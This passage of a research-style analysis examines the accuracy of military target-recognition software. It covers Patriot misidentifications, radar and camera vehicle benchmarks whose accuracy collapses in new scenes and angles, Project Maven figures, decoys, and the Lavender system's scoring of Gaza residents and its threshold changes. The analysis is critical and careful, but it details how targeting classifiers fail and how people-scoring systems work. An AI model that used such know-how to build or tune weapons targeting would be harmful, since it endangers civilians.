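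Tighter criteria might have saved the Tornado, which was a real object whose flight matched a loose missile profile. They might not have helped the F/A-18, because interference can produce a false track that fits even a strict description of a missile, and a classifier relying on that track would still get the target wrong.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had already revealed the misclassification problem, but software upgrades did not fully fix it and operator training did not cover it. Ding traces this to the way the Army bought the system, in which the contractor put off most user feedback until development was nearly complete and it was too late to change the basic design.

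### How much of the success comes from an empty sky?

Patriot did well against the missiles it was there to stop. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. With the two aircraft, that makes 11 engagements by American units, of which 18% were wrong. (Ding gives a figure of three in 12, which includes the F-16 incident, although Patriot fired nothing in that case.)

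The formula from the previous section helps explain why the share was so high. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. If each sortie counts as one non-target, the false alarm rate was 2 in 41,000, or about 0.005%. That is half the rate in the invented radar-emitter example, where precision was 99.5%, but Patriot's precision was only 82% because its targets were much rarer.

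This calculation is rough because many sorties never came near a Patriot while others passed several batteries, and the Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. Two errors are also too few to estimate a rate with any confidence. But the effect of the surroundings is large enough to be clear despite these uncertainties. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had stopped them all while making the same two mistakes, its precision would have been 99.8% with the same software. The Defense Science Board similarly judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft.

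One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There is little at that altitude to confuse with a warhead, and people would have tolerated a high risk of error in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where aircraft also fly. The Army's early guidance was not to use the automatic mode at all, but crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and Hawley argues that the apparent success made the Army complacent. He also mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft at the time.

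The classifier still matters. Harpy's frequency setting excludes nearly everything that is not a radar, and an anti-radiation missile profile based on Iraq's own missiles might well have excluded the Tornado. Either a good classifier or sparse surroundings can keep errors low, so a weapon with a loose target profile may have a clean record only because it was used where there was little else to hit. Patriot's loose criteria, for example, caused deaths only when many friendly aircraft were flying.

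People also misidentify aircraft in crowded skies. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets flying near their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a Navy investigation found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed to the mistake.

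Such cases lend some support to Heller's argument in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare these weapons with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately under stress. On his view, the fair comparison is with real soldiers, and machines will eventually follow the law of war better than real soldiers do. The incidents can't settle whether machines will do better, because nobody gave people and machines the same targets under the same conditions. In the Patriot cases, human and machine performance are hard even to separate, since crews relied on the software's labels and the software depended on crews to catch its mistakes.

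Armed forces also typically restrict these weapons to uncluttered environments, according to CEPA. It expects autonomous attack to remain confined to tasks with plenty of reliable training data, where military and civilian targets are easier to tell apart. The good record of weapons limited to narrow categories therefore comes largely from places where almost any classifier would perform better. A Harpy with the same settings may detect only air-defence radars over a desert but several civilian radars over a port.

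## What do vehicle-recognition tests show?

Tests on labelled images can provide error rates, unlike most combat records. In the main radar tests, classifiers distinguish dozens of vehicle types almost perfectly when the test images resemble the training images, but accuracy can fall to a third or less when the surroundings or the viewing angle change.

### Two radar benchmarks

Much of the public research uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a detailed image of the ground from echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects. It works at night and through cloud. In a SAR image, a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points next to a dark radar shadow. The bright points are places where metal corners reflect the radar waves strongly.

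The standard benchmark is MSTAR, which two American military research agencies released in the 1990s. It has ten vehicle types: eight armoured vehicles of Soviet design, a military lorry and a bulldozer. In the usual test, researchers train a classifier on radar images taken at a depression angle of 17° below the horizontal and test it on images taken at 15°. Modern networks get about 99% right.

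The test is easier than that score suggests. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) lists the vehicles by serial number, and the same individual vehicles appear in the training and test images. Eight of the ten types have only one vehicle each. A high score therefore means that the classifier can recognise the same T-62 tank from an angle two degrees lower. It might not recognise another T-62 with different equipment or battle damage. Researchers also know the test images in advance and can adjust their methods to suit them.

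*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger and more varied replacement dataset from China's National University of Defense Technology. It covers 40 types of civilian car, bus, van, lorry and special vehicle in five kinds of place (city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil). A drone recorded them from four angles between 15° and 60° below the horizontal, in two radar bands and four polarizations (combinations of the orientations in which the radar sends and receives waves). The best classifier got 96.4% right when the training and test images came from the same places and angles.

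That score has a weakness too, because the familiar test divides the images at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. If it assigns each image separately, about 97% of test images (1 − 0.3³) will have at least one of the other three polarizations of the same view in the training set. Similarly, Shaya warns against random divisions because images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical.

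Neither benchmark gives the false alarm rate that a weapon's users would need. Every test image contains one of the listed types, so the classifier never has to decide that there is no target. Liu and colleagues also combine the two datasets into a test with 50 types, but the overall accuracy doesn't show how many civilian vehicles the software labelled as military. Even that number could mislead, because a classifier could separate the two groups by the look of the image alone. All the military images came from an American radar of the 1990s, and all the civilian ones came from a newer Chinese radar with finer resolution.

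### How much comes from the vehicle?

A network learns whatever separates the classes in its training images, including features unrelated to the vehicle. Shaya measured how much information the background contains by training and testing networks on partly blanked images. In one version of the MSTAR images, Shaya blanked the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground. In another, Shaya blanked everything except the vehicle.

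| What the images show | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

(Shaya's 90.8% is lower than the best published score partly because Shaya used fewer training images.)

A network that is shown only the ground around a vehicle, and never the vehicle itself, can still name the MSTAR vehicle nearly three times out of four. Part of the explanation may be how the Americans collected the images. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) lists three of the ten types under one data collection and seven under another. But knowing only the collection would let a network identify about one image in five, so the ground must also differ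 between vehicles within a collection. The likely reason is that each vehicle stood on its own patch of grass while the radar recorded both the training and the test images. Researchers pointed out in 2004 and 2005 that the two sets share a background.

The 73% measures what a network could learn from the background, which may be more than an ordinary network uses. Other experiments test how much trained networks actually rely on the background. In one that Shaya cites, blanking the background cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as much as blanking the vehicle, which cut it to 27%. Some of both losses may come from the blanking itself, because the classifier was not trained on blanked images.

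The background lowers accuracy when the scene changes. For the last column of the table, Shaya trained networks on sandstone and bare soil and tested them in the city, factory and woodland. With whole images, accuracy was 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes but only 22.8% in the new ones. Removing the background raised accuracy in the new scenes by eight points, so the background had been causing some of the errors.

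Those eight points are a small part of the loss, however. The accuracy of networks that received only the vehicle still fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. Liu and colleagues describe how buildings and trees can change the radar image of the vehicle itself, by hiding part of it or by adding reflections that overlap with it. The "vehicle only" images were also larger than the typical vehicle, so they included a rim of ground, and a tighter cut might give a different result.

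Training on more radar images did not solve the problem. SARATR-X, a network from the same Chinese laboratory as ATRNet-STAR, was first trained to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 SAR images and can then be adapted to other tasks. Shaya compared it with a network first trained on ordinary photographs. The two were about equally accurate on whole images in familiar conditions. SARATR-X scored four to six points higher when the vehicle was blanked out, but it did worse than the other network in new scenes, scoring only 16.8%. Shaya suggests that filling in hidden parts may teach a network a lot about terrain texture, but has not tested this. Liu and colleagues found the opposite ranking in new scenes, though both scores were very poor, at 19.5% for SARATR-X and 16.5% for the network first trained on photographs. The ranking therefore probably depends on the details of training.

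### Viewing angles and gaps in the training data

To measure the effect of viewing angle, Shaya trained networks on 230 images of each ATRNet-STAR type, taken from one, two or three depression angles, and tested them at the others. Networks trained at a single angle averaged 87% on held-out images from that angle, 58% at 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Each 15° step therefore removed about a third of the remaining accuracy. This describes the results better than Shaya's summary of a 15 to 20 point loss per step, since the first drop was nearly 30 points. That drop may be somewhat exaggerated, because the held-out images probably included near-duplicates of training images.

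Angle matters so much because it changes a vehicle's radar image. On flat ground, a vehicle two metres high casts a radar shadow about 7.5 metres long at 15° but only 1.2 metres long at 60°. The angle also affects how far the vehicle's higher parts appear shifted towards the radar and which surfaces reflect most brightly. Networks trained at 30° and tested at 45°, or the reverse, were 71–72% accurate, but those trained without images from 60° never exceeded 42% at that angle. Shaya suspects that the image changes fastest at steep angles. This is true of the shift but not of the shadow, whose length changes fastest at shallow angles.

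Training at more angles didn't help when the total number of images stayed the same. Networks trained at 30° alone scored 71% when tested at 45°, while networks trained on the same number of images, split between 15° and 30°, scored 64% because they had fewer images from the more useful angle. Adding angles might help a developer who can collect plenty of images at each one.

In practice, developers are likely to have images of some vehicles from every angle and of others from only a few. Shaya imitated this by giving networks images of 30 types from two angles and of the other ten from one. These networks did worse on the ten types than networks given images of every type from only one angle.

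When all the training images came from 15°, accuracy at 60° was 22.4%. When 30 types also had training images from 60°, accuracy on the ten without them fell to 9.0%. The network assigned 89.5% of the images of those ten to one of the other 30 types, compared with 75% expected by chance. It had apparently learned to treat a steep viewing angle as evidence for those 30, because every 60° image in its training data showed one of them. The effect was smaller when the two angles were closer. Accuracy fell from 41.0% to 28.7% at a gap of 30°, and only from 71.0% to 68.6% at a gap of 15°.

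An overall score would hide this problem. The network got 68.6% right at 60° on the types that had images from that angle. If all 40 types were equally common in the test, its total accuracy would be about 54%, more than double the original 22.4%, even though the network had become much worse at recognising ten of the types.

A weapon that lacks training images of an enemy tank may fail to recognise it, and one that lacks images of a local make of tractor may attack farmers if the closest match is an armoured vehicle. Shaya proposes a simple check to use alongside any method for rejecting unknown objects. Because the radar's angle is known, software can look up whether it has training images of each candidate type from near that angle, and refer the case to an analyst if it doesn't. An autonomous weapon, with no analyst to consult, would have to hold fire.

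### More vehicle types or new conditions?

A broader category usually includes more types of vehicle, and a weapon usually has to detect them in more varied conditions. The results from Liu and colleagues help separate the effects of these two changes.

| Test | Types | Training images | Best accuracy | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 40 | 68,091 | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Familiar conditions, with MSTAR types added | 50 | 18,071 | 85.2% | 85.2% |
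| New radar band | 40 | 27,711 | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| New polarizations | 40 | 24,361 | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| New depression angles | 40 | 24,361 | 43.1% | 39.9% |
| New scenes | 40 | 19,584 | 33.6% | 19.5% |
| New sides of the vehicle | 40 | 18,636 | 29.0% | 26.4% |

Going from MSTAR's ten types to 40 lowers the best score by only about three points, although the vehicles and radars also differ. The drop is larger on the 50-type test, but its training set is about a quarter the size of the 40-type set, and Liu and colleagues show that accuracy on the 50-type test falls steadily as the training set shrinks. In the fairest comparison, between tests with similar numbers of training images (18,000 to 20,000), SARATR-X scored 85.2% on 50 types in familiar conditions and 19.5% on 40 types in new scenes.

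In these tests, new conditions therefore reduce accuracy far more than extra vehicle types do, although adding types that look nearly identical would reduce it more than adding distinct ones. The effect also depends on which condition changes. A new radar band or polarization makes little difference, but for most of the classifiers, images of an unfamiliar side of the vehicle reduce accuracy more than a new scene does.

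Broad categories are harder to cover because each new type needs images in every condition. With 40 types, five scenes and four depression angles, there are 800 combinations, before counting the different sides of the vehicle. ATRNet-STAR took nearly two years to make, yet it has only 11 of its 40 types in woodland and on bare soil. Most of its images come from dry nights with a light wind. An armed force would find it even harder to collect such images of an enemy's vehicles.

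### Camera images

Cameras are cheaper than synthetic aperture radar and more common on small drones. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested a vision-language model, which learns to match images with text, on 289 pictures of vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. Without extra training on military vehicles, the model sorted them into broad groups such as armoured personnel carriers, military lorries and self-propelled artillery. It classified 81% of the pictures correctly for the first video, 45% for the second and 88% for the third.

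Alblas and colleagues link the differences to video quality. Three videos are too few to estimate typical accuracy in the war, and since they are public, the model's original training data may have included them. But the same software with the same categories was right nearly nine times in ten on one video and less than half the time on another, so an average over the three would poorly reflect its accuracy on either.

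Weather and partial cover can cause losses of this size. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues tested models on photographs of 18 types of military vehicle, covering growing shares of each image with grey marks. With about 80% of the image covered, one model's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when the marks were wide bars and by 60 when they were streaks resembling rain. Bars leave whole parts of the vehicle visible, whereas streaks break up every part. Real rain looks different, so these results are more useful for comparing types of cover than for predicting accuracy in a storm.

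Extra training on military photographs improved results mainly in clear conditions. It raised one model's accuracy on clear images from 55.6% to 88.0%. But averaged over all levels of artificial snow, from none to complete cover, the original model kept 54% of its clear-image accuracy and the retrained one only 36%. Multiplying these percentages by the clear-image accuracies gives averages of about 30% and 32%, a gain of about two percentage points, compared with 32 on clear images.

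Better general-purpose models helped more. Without extra training, the original general-purpose models identified at most 35% of the clear images correctly, while the best newer one identified 88.5% and held up better under every kind of cover. Old accuracy figures can therefore understate what current software can do.

Finding a vehicle in a wide view is harder than identifying one in an image already cropped around it. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* tested publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of new military footage from France and Norway. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, and the best one reached an average precision of 29%. This measure combines precision at different detection rates and counts a detection only if the software's box overlaps enough with the true one. For small objects seen from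 the air, no detector reached 10% on a stricter version of the measure. Some detections failed only because the box left out a tank's gun barrel, which would hardly matter in combat. The detectors had no military training images, and the paper concludes that such images are still essential.

The gain from broader classes is clearest in a dataset of 9,444 photographs released with *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* (Kricheli, Vo and colleagues, 2024). Each photograph has one of 24 fine labels, such as T-72 or T-80, and one of seven coarse labels, such as tank. The paper's standard network got 54.4% of the fine labels right and 77.2% of the coarse ones. If its fine and coarse labels had always agreed with each other, about half of its fine errors would have been confusions within a coarse class, such as labeling a T-72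 as a T-80.

The network gave 7.8% of the test images contradictory coarse and fine labels, such as "tank" together with a model of howitzer. Kricheli and colleagues had software learn rules for spotting such contradictions and then retrained the network to avoid them. Accuracy rose to 62.4% for fine labels and 82.2% for coarse ones, and contradictions fell to 5.4%.

Having fewer classes doesn't ensure higher accuracy. In *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) used only five of the coarse classes, and their classifier was about 70% accurate. They were studying whether an attacker could reconstruct a classifier's training images, so they had less reason to maximise accuracy. They also used an older type of network and a reduced training set.

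This dataset contains only military vehicles, so the 77% and 82% measure how well a network separates tanks from artillery and troop carriers. They don't measure how often it would label a civilian lorry as one of these.

### The Air Force experiment and Project Maven

One older set of figures often cited in debates about military AI comes from a test of an experimental target-recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well in perfect conditions, with data from a sensor used to detect a single surface-to-surface missile. After a subtle change, it was right about 25% of the time.

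A longer passage in Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* (2021) shows that the 90% in the headline, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) reprinted, was the algorithm's confidence in its own answers. The figure is easy to misread as a success rate that the Air Force had measured or assumed. Simpson called the algorithm "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. If its confidence scores were typically around 0.9, a weapon set to act on scores above 0.8 would have acted on most of its mistakes.

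The 25% figure came from a test of an experimental program, though Military Times has since described it as accuracy in real conditions. No later results for that program seem to be public.

The other figures concern Project Maven, an American military programme that began around 2017 by using AI to find objects in drone footage and has since grown into a wider targeting network. According to Nordot, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven and 30% for Maven in snow. The drop in snow fits the other evidence on new conditions. But these figures resemble detection rates, and they come without false alarm rates for the soldiers or the software.

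An earlier figure for Maven was higher. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. Finding any vehicle is a different task from identifying a tank, and the images probably differed too, so the lower figure doesn't show that Maven got worse.

The US military doesn't seem to have published newer accuracy figures for Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 case study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reports that a unit using the system matched the best artillery efficiency in recent history with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers. That result reflects the whole process, including the people who checked the software's output, and software with a mediocre detection rate could still save them a lot of searching.

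### Decoys and camouflage

Unlike most look-alikes in these tests, decoys are designed to resemble other vehicles, so requiring a closer match to the target profile may not exclude them. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes a 2020 American exercise in which an algorithm had to find an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images. It succeeded, and the system passed the data to a Marine missile unit, according to C4ISRNET. The organisers counted this as a correct detection because the inflatable stood in for a real tank, but in a war the same output would have been a false alarm.

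A few decoys can lower precision a lot. In the invented example with 20 tanks, precision would fall from 66% to 40% if the enemy added 20 decoys and the classifier labelled them as tanks as often as it does real ones. A strike on a decoy usually just wastes a weapon, but it can also kill civilians nearby.

Camouflage initially causes misses because it makes real targets look less like the training images. It can still lead to wrong strikes if users respond by lowering the threshold for identifying a target.

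## Can a machine tell a fighter from a civilian?

A camera can detect a uniform, a rifle or raised hands, and software will probably get better at recognising all three. But whether an attacker may lawfully shoot someone depends on whether the person belongs to an armed force, what they are doing and why, and whether they are still able and willing to fight. Some of these facts are not visible, so software could recognise every cue correctly and still select a civilian as a target.

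### Membership, participation and surrender

Soldiers of a regular army are the easiest case. They normally wear uniforms, and an attacker may target nearly all of them, including cooks and clerks, whatever they are doing. Their helmets, equipment and the pattern of their uniforms are visible at close range. But camouflage makes soldiers harder to see, and some civilians wear army surplus clothing.

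Members of armed groups often wear no uniform. On the ICRC's reading of the law, a continuous role in the fighting makes them targets, so someone who only cooks or keeps accounts for the group remains a civilian. Some governments define membership more broadly. Either way, the evidence for membership comes mostly from records, testimony and long observation, so a drone cannot establish it by watching someone for thirty seconds.

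A civilian can also become a target by taking a direct part in hostilities. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law and the Challenge of AI-Mediated Civilian Cyber Operations* (Saito, Godsoe and Tan, 2026) summarises the test the ICRC proposed in 2009, which requires an act to meet three conditions. The act must be likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. It must cause that harm directly, either in one causal step or as an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation. It must also be designed to support one side against another. The civilian loses protection only while participating.

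A sensor can sometimes detect an act, such as someone firing a mortar, but the act's purpose and its causal link to harm are harder to detect. Under the ICRC's test, a person who plants a roadside bomb takes a direct part in hostilities, but a person who assembled or smuggled its components does not. A civilian who keeps lookout for an ambush also takes a direct part, even if the ambush would have succeeded anyway. From the air, the lookout looks like someone waiting by the road for a lift, because the people they are working with are out of view.

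Even someone who is clearly a soldier stops being a lawful target once they are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. Under the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, this covers anyone who is in the enemy's hands, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

Surrender has the clearest cues, because people who surrender want the enemy to notice. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller argue that a weapon only has to recognise actions that clearly express the intention to surrender, such as raising a white flag or throwing up one's hands, and need not understand the context. They expect machines to manage this eventually, if they can't already. A white flag is a better-defined category than "fighter", but Trabucco and Heller cite no test of such recognition,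 and soldiers can't signal surrender to a weapon they don't know is there.

Wounded and captured soldiers are harder to recognize. A soldier lying still may be unconscious, asleep, dead or taking aim. Prisoners walking in a column may look like any other soldiers on the move, especially if trees hide the guards.

### A man with a rifle

Suppose a drone's camera shows a man with a rifle walking along the edge of a field. He could be any of the people in this table.

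| Who he is | Lawful target? | What a camera might catch | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy soldier | Yes | Uniform, helmet, other soldiers nearby | Which army he belongs to, if both wear similar clothing |
| A civilian guard | No, unless he takes a direct part in hostilities | Civilian clothes, staying close to one building | Who employs him and what he is there to prevent |
| A farmer | No | Tools, animals, a regular route | That he carries the rifle against thieves |
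| A fighter giving up | No, once he has clearly signalled it | Raised hands, a white cloth, a dropped rifle | A signal he gave before the camera found him |

The rifle itself may be hard to recognise. At a distance of one kilometre, a camera with a 10° field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide covers a width of about 175 metres, so each pixel spans nine centimetres. A 90-centimetre rifle and the handle of a hoe would both appear about ten pixels long and less than one pixel thick.

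Zooming in to a 1° field of view makes the rifle about 100 pixels long and six or seven thick. That thickness is close to the eight pixels, or four line pairs, that John Johnson's rule for human observers would require for recognition. But the picture is now only 17 metres across, so a weapon zoomed in this far on one man cannot search for others. Software may need fewer pixels if it also uses how a person carries the object, but a man can carry a hoe on his shoulder just as he would a rifle.

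Watching for longer would help identify the guard and the farmer, whose routines differ from a soldier's. It would help less with surrender, which can happen in seconds. A weapon that begins its final dive from 500 metres at 50 metres a second takes ten seconds to arrive, and a soldier can drop his rifle and raise his hands in two seconds. The software would have to keep checking for surrender throughout the dive, and the weapon would have to be able to turn away.

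When doubt remains, the law presumes that a person is a civilian. A weapon that followed this rule would have to hold fire against anyone whose only sign of being a fighter was a rifle.

### Tests of easier tasks

Trabucco and Heller report that PatScan, a security system for doorways and turnstiles, can identify the type of weapon a person is carrying, even a concealed one, with nearly 95% accuracy, and they say its military use is clear. But people pass through a doorway one at a time and at close range, which makes the task much easier than detecting weapons from a drone. Accuracy is also a poor measure when few people are armed. If one visitor in 100 carries a weapon, a system that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate. Even a perfect weapon detector would show only that someone is armed, which is true of at least the first three men in the table.

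The detectors that researchers tried on French and Norwegian military footage had to find people but not sort them into soldiers and civilians. Other software has tried to do that for some time. Hughes, a legal scholar who wrote about deep learning and the law of war around 2019, cites a 2016 press report of algorithms that could distinguish combatants from civilians, and mentions others that could recognise police uniforms. Recognising uniforms would not help much against a group whose members don't wear them.

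A more relevant test would use footage of soldiers, armed guards, farmers with tools and people surrendering, filmed from several heights and in different seasons. The training and test footage would show different people, and the results would list separately how often the software labelled each kind of civilian as a fighter and how often it missed a surrender. If actors played all the roles, the "fighter" and the "farmer" would differ just in their costumes and instructions, so a high score would show only that the software could recognise those differences.

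### Disputed labels

Footage from a real war does not rely on costumes, but its labels would have to come from intelligence files, which can be wrong. The people who write the files may also disagree about what "fighter" means. One Israeli intelligence officer, quoted in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), asked whether "Hamas operative" includes someone who helps the organisation without a salary, or someone who has left it. More surveillance would not answer this, because two analysts with identical information about a man could still label him differently if their definitions differed. A classifier trained on their labels would learn some mixture of the two definitions.

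Official definitions can also be broad. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) notes that the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups and detained people merely for belonging to banned organisations. If developers used similar definitions to train targeting software, it would learn to flag people it would be unlawful to attack. Human Rights Watch raises this as a risk but does not claim to know which definition the developers used.

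### How Lavender scored people

Lavender, the Israeli decision-support system, is the best-documented case of software that sorts people into suspected fighters and everyone else. Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that it drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

Nobody outside the military knows the full list of inputs. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine" that uses hundreds or thousands of features, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that people in a devastated territory also change phones and move repeatedly to survive. A feature that was informative before the war could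 therefore become nearly useless during it, much as a radar classifier fails in unfamiliar surroundings. Viveros Álvarez (2024) warns in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* that links as weak as having attended the same school could also count against someone.

Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses positive-unlabelled learning. It infers this from a talk that Unit 8200's head of data science gave in February 2023. In this method, developers give the software a list of known militants and a much larger set of people whose status nobody has established. The software learns what distinguishes those on the list from the rest. Suppose that a fraction *c* of all militants are on the list, and that they are a random sample of militants. Then for a person with characteristics *x*:

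P(listed | *x*) = *c* × P(militant | *x*)

Dividing the first probability by *c* gives the one the users want.

Lavender was probably not trained on a random sample of militants. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, yet most of the people Lavender marked were supposedly junior. The software may have learned the habits of better-known militants and looked for those habits in people with different roles. This kind of training data also contains no confirmed civilians, so developers cannot use it to measure directly how often the software marks civilians as militants.

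In the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, doctoral researcher Emelie Andersin instead describes the method as supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples. Public information does not show which description is right. Both methods depend on the list of known militants. A source who worked with Lavender's data science team said this list included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He warned that training on their communications would make the system more likely to select other civilians with similar habits.

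### How a score became a category

Officers chose a threshold rating, and anyone rated above it became a potential target. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the army lowered the threshold on days without enough targets. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people, and when the definition of a Hamas operative was broader, it flagged police officers and civil defence staff.

In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Rainer Rehak and the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock, Rehak says that the threshold depended on how many aircraft and munitions were available. Lowering the threshold because aircraft are available changes who counts as a fighter for reasons unrelated to anything those people have done. This differs from keeping the threshold fixed and attacking those with the highest scores first when aircraft are scarce, which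 would be reasonable if everyone above the threshold were a lawful target.

In the same interview, Woodcock cites a figure from the arms company Elbit Systems: 850,000 targets detected in Gaza and Lebanon by the end of 2025. Lavender may not have produced any of these detections, so its error rate should not be applied to them.

### Where the 10% error comes from

According to +972 Magazine, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged. They found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved wide use of the system. On this account, the disputed 10% is the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly. It does not measure how many of all civilians the system flagged.

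The main weakness of the check is that it is unclear what staff counted as an error. +972 Magazine describes the 10% in one passage as people wrongly identified as affiliated with Hamas and in another as people who were not in its military wing. The difference matters because Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, so a police officer or clerk could be affiliated with Hamas without being a lawful target. If the first description is right, the share who were not fighters could have been well above 10%. The sample size matters less. If staff checked 300 people, random variation would put the true share of correct identifications between about 86% and 93%.

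The result also applies only to the threshold in use at the time. People just above the threshold are the least certain cases, and lowering it adds more of them. As a hypothetical example, suppose 90% of the first 20,000 people flagged were militants but only half of the next 17,000 were. Militants would then make up 72% of all 37,000, although the original check would still have been accurate for the people it covered.

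Andersin suggests that a 10% error rate among 37,000 people means that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified. That rate gives an uncertain estimate of 3,700 people wrongly flagged by the system, not of how many were attacked. No outside body has audited the figure, and RUSI notes that nobody can fully verify the reporting without access to the system.

The officers also described very little checking of individual cases. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person marked as a junior militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The same officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Confirming the target's sex would not catch these mistakes. Viveros Álvarez warns that biased software may treat all civilian men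 as combatants, and the human check this officer described had a similar bias.

### The army's reply

The Israeli military rejects much of this. Its statement, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. The military denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions, and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. It later told The Washington Post, in a statement also carried by the NZ Herald, that such tools had if anything made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

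The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is hard to reconcile with the 2023 talk by a Unit 8200 officer. He described software that rated people by their similarity to known militants, and said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that people made the final decisions.

The evidence about the checks is less clear. The statement and the testimony could both be accurate, since officers under pressure could skip independent verification even if the rules require it. But the testimony is anonymous, and the army has not published records of how long reviews took or how many recommendations analysts rejected. Supporting the claim of greater accuracy would also require comparing the army's targeting before and after it had the software.

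### From Lavender to autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, which campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, both accept that Lavender is not such a weapon. Wood and colleagues caution that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. For example, Lavender's 10% error rate is not an estimate of how often a weapon with a camera would mistake a civilian for a fighter. Lavender had records of people's contacts and movements, which are better evidence of membership than a few minutes of video. But those records could not show whether someone was wounded or surrendering at the moment of attack, which a camera might.

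The difficulty of defining the category applies to both. For a weapon to learn to attack "fighters", people have to choose examples of fighters and a threshold. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch attributes the harm partly to human decisions about how to use the technology. If commanders lowered an autonomous weapon's threshold in the way the Israeli officers described, it would attack everyone who scored above the new threshold without even a 20-second check.

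A weapon that searches for people on a list made by a system like Lavender could also repeat that system's errors. Andersin describes Israel's use of facial recognition at checkpoints in Gaza, where the software reportedly flagged some civilians as wanted militants. Poor light, movement and awkward angles make such false matches more likely. Even a correct match shows only who someone is, not whether that person belongs on the list or is still able to fight.

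### Machines compared with soldiers

The ICRC thinks these difficulties are serious enough to rule out autonomous attacks on people. In a passage that Trabucco and Heller quote, it argues that protecting civilians and people who are out of the fight requires humans to make difficult judgements about conduct, intent and causes in a specific attack. The roboticist Noel Sharkey says that programmers have no definition of a civilian that they could turn into code.

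The legal scholar Elliot Winter divides the task into observation, recognition and judgement. Trabucco and Heller report his view that machines have had successes in the first two but still lag behind people in judgement. Hughes similarly finds that deep learning could lawfully recognise targets only in very narrow circumstances, partly because such software can seem to work when it doesn't. He was writing about older systems, and the best new image models recognise military vehicles far better than earlier ones. But better recognition alone does not enable a weapon to determine why someone is standing beside a road.

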